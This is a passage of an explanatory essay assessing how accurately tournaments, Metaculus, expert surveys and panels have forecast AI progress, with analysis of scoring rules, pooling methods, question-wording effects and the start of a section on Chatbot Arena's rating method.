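The median was much better than the typical individual but still badly wrong about AI. Pooling removed the scatter among forecasts but not the error that participants shared. Each group's central forecast was too low on these four outcomes, and adding a thousand superforecasters with the same outlook would only have made the 2.3 per cent estimate for Olympiad gold more precise. Combining the two groups would not have corrected the forecast either, since an equal mix of their averages is about 17 per cent.

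The experts' AI forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters', but perhaps only because the experts expected faster progress and AI did advance quickly, not because they understood it better. Climate specialists also expected faster technical progress in their field than the superforecasters did, and this made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air that year, the specialists' median was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, while the actual amount was 0.01 million.

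### Metaculus and earlier contests

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest to predict future scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, and scores on MATH rose far faster in the first year than the contestants expected. Those results came out in mid-2022, while the tournament was still running, yet its participants also underestimated progress on MATH. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the journalist Kelsey Piper and a co-author conclude that machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people failed to foresee how fast language models would improve in 2022 and 2023.

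Metaculus has a longer record. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions there on AI progress, with prize money for the forecasters and horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto's analysis for Open Philanthropy (2023) covers the 69 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

Prieto tested for bias by checking where each outcome fell within the crowd's forecast distribution. If a crowd is calibrated, about a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of its distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on. The outcomes of all 69 questions taken together were consistent with this, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies'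 share prices, though chance could explain that error.

However, the overestimates may be weak evidence about AI. As Prieto points out, one of the computing questions used a list of supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of new papers in any six months may depend on when conferences are held. Most of the questions also came due before or shortly after ChatGPT's release.

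The crowd's average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and spreading probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. An earlier set of AI questions, which top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety specialists answered in 2019 and 2020, averaged 1.77, but only 11 of its resolved questions were numerical. The later questions may have been harder, or the people answering them less careful. About 70 per cent of the later forecasts still scored above zero, and those with longer horizons did no worse.

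Questions that attracted more forecasters did not get more accurate forecasts. The number of forecasters per question ranged from about 25 to 100. If their errors had been independent, this fourfold increase should have halved the standard error of their mean forecast. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, it would have raised the effective number of independent judgements only from 3.0 to 3.3, too small a gain to notice. The lack of a visible benefit therefore fits correlated errors better, but the 69 questions varied so much in difficulty that they could also have hidden a real benefit.

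A claim that Metaculus forecasts were "near chance" was based on a Brier score of 0.237 for a small set of AI questions. Metaculus staff replied by scoring a wider set, with 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. The published median scored 0.207 on the yes-or-no questions. That is better than chance, but a perfectly calibrated crowd could get about the same score by saying 70 or 30 per cent every time. In a simulation by the staff, a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 on these questions nearly a quarter of the time.

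For numerical questions, the staff used a measure related to the Brier score. It treats a forecast of a number, such as a benchmark score, as a set of yes-or-no forecasts about whether the result will fall below each possible value, and averages their Brier scores. The median scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly.

The same analysis gives some direct evidence on whether correcting for shared error improves AI forecasts. Metaculus computed a second forecast that gave more weight to people with good records and extremised the result. It did better than the median on yes-or-no questions (0.182 against 0.207) but slightly worse on numerical ones (0.103 against 0.096). The gap on numerical questions was wider under the log score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A staff member explained in the comments that the median had been overconfident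 on its worst numerical questions and that extremising had made this worse.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In late 2024, the website AI Digest opened a survey on what AI would be able to do a year later. It drew 421 forecasters, mostly through social media and the site's newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, which suggested that any bias they had would be towards predicting fast progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the results with the survey's organisers.

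| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

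On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is the level of human experts. The median forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, while the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high and the forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low.

The FrontierMath result depended a good deal on when people answered the survey. While it was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24 per cent on a benchmark where the previous best was 2 per cent. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates forecasts made before the announcement from those made after it. The earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025 was already too low by the end of 2024, while the later group gave much higher figures. The later respondents were right to learn from the result, but this also means that one announcement moved hundreds of forecasts at once. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, still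 came third despite registering her answers on 13 December, a week before the announcement, as she recounts on her blog Planned Obsolescence.

Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen people gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some had ignored the trend and argued only that the benchmark was hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. Because this second argument is about disclosure, someone who made it could have judged the models' abilities correctly and still lost points.

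Other questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own danger ratings for its models. The median probabilities were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, giving the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50 per cent each time. However, three questions are far too few to judge the crowd's accuracy. A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

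The largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The organisers had given all forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI number that was already several months old. A more accurate starting figure was $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to multiply by about 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the more accurate figure. The outdated number therefore accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the miss, and underestimated growth accounts for the rest.

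The same people overestimated public concern. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did.

### The expert panel and Todd's comparison

The institute's expert panel, LEAP, answers new questions every month, according to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel began in mid-2025, so few of its questions have resolved, but actual results have already passed several of its forecasts for the end of 2026.

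*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, matching the 2030 forecast by about the time the results were written up.

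However, the test had only 15 problems, so 33 per cent means five correct answers, and each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points. According to a comment on the institute's post, the four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to the set that models could already solve. The median expert's forecast was still too low, but the jump in ability was probably smaller than the scores suggest.

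Measured progress also quickly caught up with the panel's end-of-2026 forecasts for METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success, which had medians between 3 and 3.5 hours. The best measured horizon was 1.5 hours when that survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when a model would manage 8-hour tasks. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert, so superforecasters no longer always predict slower progress than experts do.

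Todd (2026) compares the widest range of groups, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and has been a LEAP panellist since August 2025. In his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most, experts did better but were still too slow, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anything company leaders promised within six months should have been expected in six to 18 months.

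Todd forecast a best score on FrontierMath of 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent by 2030, higher than most panellists did. The best score was 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. One LEAP question whose deadline has passed was about the share of work tasks people would do with AI's help by the end of 2025. Most panellists expected 4 per cent, and the actual share was 5.7 per cent.

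Todd scored his own forecasts alongside his competitors', and he chose which questions to discuss and which informal remarks to count as predictions. His finding that nearly everyone expected progress to be too slow also favours him, because he had expected faster progress than most and had argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He does report his failures. Three of his five formal forecasts gave ranges that included the outcome, and he calls the other two much too slow. He had also given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, though nobody has yet formally validated the proof.

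The comparison should also be discounted a little because it was made before the deadline. If someone forecasts a best score of 14 per cent by December 2026, a higher score can prove the forecast too low at any time, but nobody can prove it too high until December. The questions that already have an obvious answer in October will therefore mostly be ones where the crowd expected too little progress. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out much too high, but it is still undecided. A fair estimate of the panel's bias would require waiting for the deadline and scoring every question that shared it.

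### Where forecasters expected too much, or got it right

Most forecasters on the panel expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, says there haven't been any. Hanania similarly argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted AI would improve very quickly have been right, but that the growth and job losses many expected to follow have yet to appear.

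The crowd deserves some credit for this, but not much. GDP and total employment rarely change much in two years, so someone who knew nothing about AI could have been right by predicting no change. The no-change rule did well in the 2022 tournament for the same reason. A harder test would be a question where predicting no change was likely to be wrong.

In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when machines would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing school essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the predictions with what had happened by about 2022 and judged them "just right" overall. An overall verdict can hide large errors in both directions, as the Metaculus questions showed, but this one is evidence against the idea that researchers always underestimate AI progress.

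Famous individuals have often expected AI to progress faster than it has. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions. Of the five that have come due, only Olympiad gold by 2025 came true. The misses include the obsolescence of radiologists, AI that writes 90 per cent of code, and AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site is unsigned and picks what it calls the loudest predictions, so its 20 per cent success rate is weak evidence about AI leaders in general. It also contradicts Todd less than it seems to, because the site counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, whereas Todd's rule counts it as roughly right.

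Whether AI progress has kept pace with *AI 2027*, a scenario depicting an unusually fast takeoff, depends on the measure. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when by Todd's account Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd also cites an estimate that overall AI progress has been only 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario.

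### Why the benchmark forecasts were too low

Todd blames his early misses mainly on his choice of trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace. He often forecast a pace halfway between the two, but progress stayed fast. The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon fit this explanation. The horizon would have to double about every seven months to get from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to the 3.4 hours the experts forecast for the end of December. Seven months was METR's original estimate of the long-run doubling time, and the more recent trend has been faster.

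Forecasters should pay no less attention to trends. In the 2022 tournament, simple trend extrapolation beat most individuals and was at least as good as their median forecast. On Cybench, some of the forecasters whose predictions were too low hadn't used the trend at all. Forecasters have to decide how many years of data to extend, and if they all settle on the same compromise, they will all be wrong in the same direction. That compromise was reasonable in early 2025, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed.

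Todd's other explanation is that benchmark scores tend to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100 per cent. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem double every three months, starting from a score of 2 per cent. The score would be about 7.5 per cent after six months, 25 per cent after a year and 84 per cent after two years. Someone who extended a straight line from the first six months would expect only 13 per cent after a year and 24 per cent after two.

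This probably explains some of the low forecasts for FrontierMath, where scores started near zero. It explains the 2025 survey less well. People who forecast SWE-bench Verified knew about the curve, and some argued that scores climb fast once they reach the steep part, but their forecasts were too high. Revenue and time horizons have no ceiling at 100 per cent, so they don't follow this kind of S-shaped curve, yet forecasters underestimated both. They may have underestimated exponential growth in general, including the lower part of a benchmark curve.

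The four misses may also be weaker evidence of bias than they appear, because MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad all tested systems that came from the same rapid improvement in language models. The tournament's figures can be read as the probability each group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. A calibrated crowd's figures should average about 50 per cent over many questions. If the four outcomes were unrelated, the chance of a calibrated crowd averaging as low as the superforecasters' 9.7 per cent would be about 1 in 1,000. If they were one outcome measured four ways, it would be about 1 in 10. For the experts' 24.6 per cent, the chances are about 1 in 25 and 1 in 4. The true chance for each group must lie between its two figures, and is nearer the second the more closely the four scores move together.

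If one surprise in 2022 and 2023 explained the whole record, forecasts made after it should have been too high about as often as too low. The 2025 survey roughly fits this pattern on benchmarks, with two medians about right, one too high and two too low. But revenue forecasts were too low for both 2025 and 2026, and the panel's forecasts for programming and time horizons were too low even after three years of similar news. These later misses are not independent either, since faster models also bring in more revenue. But they come from new periods, so it is hard to attribute the whole record to one surprise.

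Reliance on slower, older trends looks like the best of the three explanations because it applies to revenue and time horizons as well as benchmarks. Adding the measured past bias to the next forecast would have helped on Cybench but made the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and public concern worse. This correction would also fail if progress slowed down.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

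The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on early questions would show whose long-run forecasts to believe. They divided participants into quarters by accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared each quarter's estimates of the main risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Part of the reason may be that 38 questions measure skill imprecisely and many of them had nothing to do with AI, both of which would weaken any real correlation. But the 2025 survey, which was entirely about AI, gave a similar result. People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

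People can also agree on what the next benchmark score will be but disagree about what it means. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is over whether high benchmark scores mean such AI is closer, which no forecast of next year's scores can settle.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The tournament's next group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the domain experts 9 per cent.

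## Surveys about distant AI milestones

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, but researchers can check whether similar people give similar answers when the wording changes, and whether different groups agree. AI Impacts deliberately varied the wording of its surveys, and the forecast dates moved by decades.

### From three answers to a date

AI Impacts has run its survey four times. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added four publication venues, and the number of participants rose from 738 to 2,778. People from the new venues had much the same opinions as people from the old ones.

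*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that about 15 per cent of the people contacted in 2023 took part. For the fourth round, in December 2024, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers. Of these, 2,052 (10 per cent) replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results. The analysis covers 1,580 of the replies, because AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

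Low response rates bias a survey's results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. In *FAQ*, a defence of the method, Grace, the 2023 paper's first author, points out that a larger rival survey had a response rate of 4 per cent. Busy senior people do seem to be under-represented. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with over 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

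The invitation list may be a bigger problem. Researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less at these venues, so the survey probably reaches too few of them. If they expect faster progress than academics do, the pooled date is too late. But Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent optimists about the field's potential, which would make the date too early. Nobody has measured which bias is larger.

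A random half of participants see the probabilities 10, 50 and 90 per cent and estimate how many years it will take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half see periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and estimate the probability of HLMI within each. The researchers fit a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, which gives a curve showing the probability that person assigns to HLMI by any given year. They then average the curves year by year. If three people's curves are at 80, 40 and 15 per cent in 2045, the pooled curve is at 45 per cent. The headline date is the year in which the pooled curve reaches 50 per cent.

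A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data and shows how bad the fit can be. One respondent gave a probability of 90 per cent within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98 per cent. However, using more flexible curves that match every answer exactly hardly changed the pooled result.

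### Same people, different wording

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked 774 of the participants when all occupations would be fully automatable, by the same standard as for HLMI. The pooled date was 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI. The figures below for the first three rounds come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and those for the fourth come from Portfolio.

| Survey | HLMI (all tasks) | All occupations | Gap in years |
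|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, yet respondents in every round put it more than half a century later.

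Asking for years instead of probabilities also changes the forecast date for the same milestone. In the raw 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median respondent asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50 per cent chance said 20. The median respondent asked for the probability within 20 years said 30 per cent, and reached 50 per cent only at 40 years. After curve-fitting, the two versions put the 50 per cent point 17 and 34 years away, in 2040 and 2057. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between them.

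AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions at random, so the two groups should have held nearly the same opinions. Their pooled curves can't both be calibrated, and inviting more people would not close the gap between them. The survey's researchers count such effects as evidence that the forecasts are inaccurate. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess. That may be true, but it doesn't mean AI researchers can reliably predict when HLMI will arrive.

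How the question was asked had a much larger effect in a related survey, where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. Those who saw examples of the odds of rare events gave far lower estimates. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them might be smaller.

One reply is that the questions about tasks and occupations mean different things to respondents. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have considered physical work only when they read about occupations,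 or imagined employers replacing their staff despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

The explanation about physical work looks doubtful, because most of the jobs respondents named as the last to be automated were not manual. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and health care with 56. If respondents were thinking of adoption instead, they may be competent, but 2116 isn't an estimate of what they were asked to predict. AI Impacts could investigate this by giving a random group the occupation question without the preceding examples and with the assumption about undisrupted science.

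The version of the question that asks for years and the version that asks for probabilities define high-level machine intelligence in the same words, so a difference in meaning cannot explain the gap between their answers. This gap is the better evidence against the experts' competence. Adamczewski suggests that a purist might call the experts' opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that they disagree.

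### Revisions between rounds

Changes between rounds are easier to interpret than the dates themselves because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly constant. In 2023, even under the wording that produced the later forecast, respondents expected HLMI in 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so opinion had moved whichever wording is used.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT and widely publicised open letters about AI risk came out between the two surveys, so thousands of respondents were reacting to much the same news. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys changed far less. Their expected dates moved one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later.

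All three revisions of the HLMI date since 2016 have made it earlier. If respondents had fully accounted for what they knew, each revision should have been about equally likely to go either way, and all three would go the same way about a quarter of the time. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that the next revision will also be earlier, especially since the first moved the date by only a year. It does fit the tendency of the same kinds of forecaster to underestimate benchmark scores. AI Impacts collected the answers behind the 2042 date 21 months before publishing it in September 2026.

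Mathematics may provide an early check on some long-range forecasts. In 2023 the pooled even-odds date for AI to prove theorems publishable in top journals was 22 years away. The date for solving long-standing problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years away, around 2050. If mathematicians validate the proof that OpenAI claimed in September 2026, AI will have reached the second milestone about 24 years early. That wouldn't prove the forecast was badly calibrated, because an even-odds date leaves plenty of room for an earlier result. Experts also disagreed about this milestone in LEAP's 2025 survey. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 per cent.

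### How the pooling rule changes the curve

AI Impacts averages probabilities. If it averaged years instead, a few enormous answers would dominate the result. Among respondents asked when full automation of occupations would have a 50 per cent chance, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000 years. That mean is too distorted to publish, so the realistic choice is between the mean and the median of the probabilities.

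The mean and median forecasts can differ a lot. Suppose five people give a milestone probabilities of 0, 5, 20, 60 and 95 per cent by 2040, and 5, 40, 90, 100 and 100 per cent by 2100. The mean rises from 36 to 67 per cent, while the median rises from 20 to 90. The two highest answers pull the mean up for 2040, and the two lowest pull it down for 2100. The median therefore makes the group look more certain about when the milestone will arrive. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real survey answers.

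He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0 or 1. If one forecaster says 10 per cent and another lowers her answer from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5 to 5.05 per cent, but the geometric mean falls from about 3.2 to 1 per cent. In the survey, however, many people answered exactly 0 or 100 per cent. A single zero would make the pooled probability zero, so he couldn't use this rule without deciding how to trim the extreme answers.

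His preferred analysis takes the median and combines the answers about tasks and occupations, giving the two questions equal weight. The table compares this analysis with curves that use AI Impacts' method.

| Curve for the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

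Adamczewski's even-odds date of 2073 is 26 years later than the well-known 2047, mainly because he combined the questions. When he analysed each question on its own, his method, which uses the median instead of the mean, gave nearly the same even-odds year as AI Impacts' method. The choice of mean or median matters much more for the dates at low and high probabilities, and the 20 per cent date is more relevant than the 50 per cent one to someone planning for an early arrival.

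He has only "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and moderate confidence in combining the questions. He argues for combining them because people will quote one number anyway and will tend to pick the same one. He looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the date for occupations. This is a fair complaint about how people use the survey, but if respondents understood the two questions differently, 2073 is not an answer to either question.

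Respondents also disagreed widely, which a single date doesn't show. On the combined question, the middle half gave probabilities between 1 and 60 per cent for 2048. For full automation of occupations by 2080 or 2100, answers clustered near zero and near 100 per cent, so a probability in the middle represents few respondents' views. The published confidence intervals don't measure this disagreement. They narrowed in 2023 because the sample grew, even though opinions had not converged.

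### Different groups, different definitions

Several other groups have given dates for something like HLMI. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists about an AGI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on risks to humanity's survival, asked attendees when AI could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the job roles in the 2025 economy, and published answers from 59 people.

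| Group | Milestone | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors, December 2024 | All tasks | 2042 |
| AI authors, December 2024 | All occupations | 2098 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Over 90 per cent of job roles | 2033 |

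LEAP's dates need adjusting before they are compared with the others, because they are conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. The median date on that condition is 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50 = 40 per cent. The experts also gave a 75 per cent chance by 2065 on the same condition, or about 60 per cent overall. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent between those years, perhaps around 2057. This figure is rough because it multiplies medians from two questions, and medians don't always combine consistently. It is also an estimate of when the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI is built.

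Forecasts from the same sample can vary widely with the definition used. In the latest round of AI Impacts' survey, changing "tasks" to "occupations" added 56 years to the forecast. Small changes in wording can also spoil comparisons over time. Researchers followed up the 2016 survey in 2019, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the follow-up reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI.

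Different groups gave substantially different dates when asked the same question, though the differences were smaller than the one between tasks and occupations. LEAP's superforecasters dated AGI three years earlier than its experts did. For METR's 8-hour tasks, the public's median date was 2037, seven years later than the experts'. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other researchers did.

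The safety leaders' date differs from the others in both sample and definition. Their question used much of AI Impacts' wording about occupations, including the instruction to consider feasibility, but "over 90 per cent" is easier to reach than "all". A decades-long delay in automating the last few occupations could alone explain a good part of the 65 years between 2033 and 2098. Physical work probably explains little of the gap, since one attendee said that excluding it would bring the date forward by only one to three years.

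Selection must also have affected the answers. People who think AGI is a century away have less reason to make a career of preventing an AI catastrophe, and the organisers acknowledged that the group was self-selected. None of the 59 put the date for a 50% chance of AGI later than 2045. Their close agreement is poor evidence for an early date, because believing in one helps explain why they attended the summit. They may still be right, and some may know things that academic researchers don't.

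Under a looser definition, respondents can place the milestone in the past. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an online survey of 103 researchers in October 2026 that defined AGI as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Such a system already existed, according to 22.3 per cent of them. This group and LEAP's median expert may disagree less about today's systems than their dates for the milestone suggest.

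On Metaculus, the crowd's date for "weakly general AI", a lower bar than most of these milestones, moved later between 2025 and 2026. A date can move later even if forecasters don't expect slower progress. For example, if someone always thinks an event that hasn't happened yet has a 20 per cent chance of happening in the next year, her even-odds date is always about three years away. Between 2025 and 2026 it moves from 2028 to 2029, although her opinion of the technology hasn't changed. The number of years remaining is therefore often more informative than the date. AI Impacts' HLMI forecast went from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

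### When a vote share became a probability

A LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and outcompete any human software engineer. The average expert's answer for that scenario was 23 per cent. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, although the survey had not asked for a probability.

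Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the discrepancy, and another user, titotal, explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A forecaster's expected vote share depends on how likely she thinks rapid progress is and on how she expects the panel to vote in each case.

Suppose Ann gives rapid progress a 10 per cent chance. She expects half the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 per cent to choose it even if it doesn't, since people will disagree about what counts. Her expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 20 = 23 per cent. Ben gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance. He also expects half the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, but only 5 per cent otherwise, so his expected share is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 5 = 23 per cent. Ann and Ben give the same answer, although Ben thinks rapid progress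 is four times as likely as Ann does.

Their best answers also depend on the scoring rule. The institute used squared error, which rewards reporting the expected share. Under absolute error, their best answers would have been the median of the shares they thought possible, which is 20 per cent for Ann and 5 per cent for Ben.

titotal doubts that many panellists did any such calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what it was asking. One superforecaster on the panel admitted to having misread it. If nearly everyone misread it as a request for their own probability of each scenario, the original report would have been roughly right by accident. Nobody knows how many did, so neither reading of the 23 per cent is safe.

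Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could load and unload a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Respondents had no slower option, which may have led them to treat considerable progress as the minimum. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covered outcomes slower than the slow scenario. Respondents who expected slower progress could therefore answer the question, but the lack of a slower option could still have influenced the answers.

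The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It also changed its launch post, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Its researchers defended the design by saying that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. As in reciprocal scoring, the panel's collective judgement takes the place of a known correct answer. The researchers added that the report's five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that this error didn't overturn them.

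titotal's proposed remedy is to ask panellists directly for their probability of each scenario, and then to ask how they expect the panel to vote. The institute could score only the answers about the vote, but it would also know what each panellist believed about AI progress.

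## Rankings of AI models by public vote

Voters on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) have an easier task than people asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, because they can see both of the answers they are comparing. But the companies that make the models care a great deal about the rankings, and some have had ways to improve their models' positions that their rivals lacked.

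### From a vote to a score

Arena chooses two unnamed models to answer a visitor's prompt, and the visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting. Chen and colleagues studied a log that includes 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. About 64 per cent of those votes picked a winner, 18.7 per cent were ties and 17.0 per cent were "both are bad".

A plain win rate would flatter models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every competitor a rating. If d is A's rating minus B's, then

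P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If every vote picked a winner, a model with a 50-point lead over another would win about 57 per cent of the votes between them, since 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)) is about 0.57. A 100-point lead would give it 64 per cent, and a 400-point lead 91 per cent.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* that Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model. If 36 per cent of votes are ties or "both are bad", and all of these count as half-wins, a model needs to win about 61 per cent of the remaining votes to lead by 50 points.

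Arena chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A wins 60 of its 100 votes against model B, and B wins 64 of its 100 against model C. These results correspond to a 70-point lead for A over B and a 100-point lead for B over C. A is therefore rated 170 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 73 per cent of votes against C, even though nobody has compared them.

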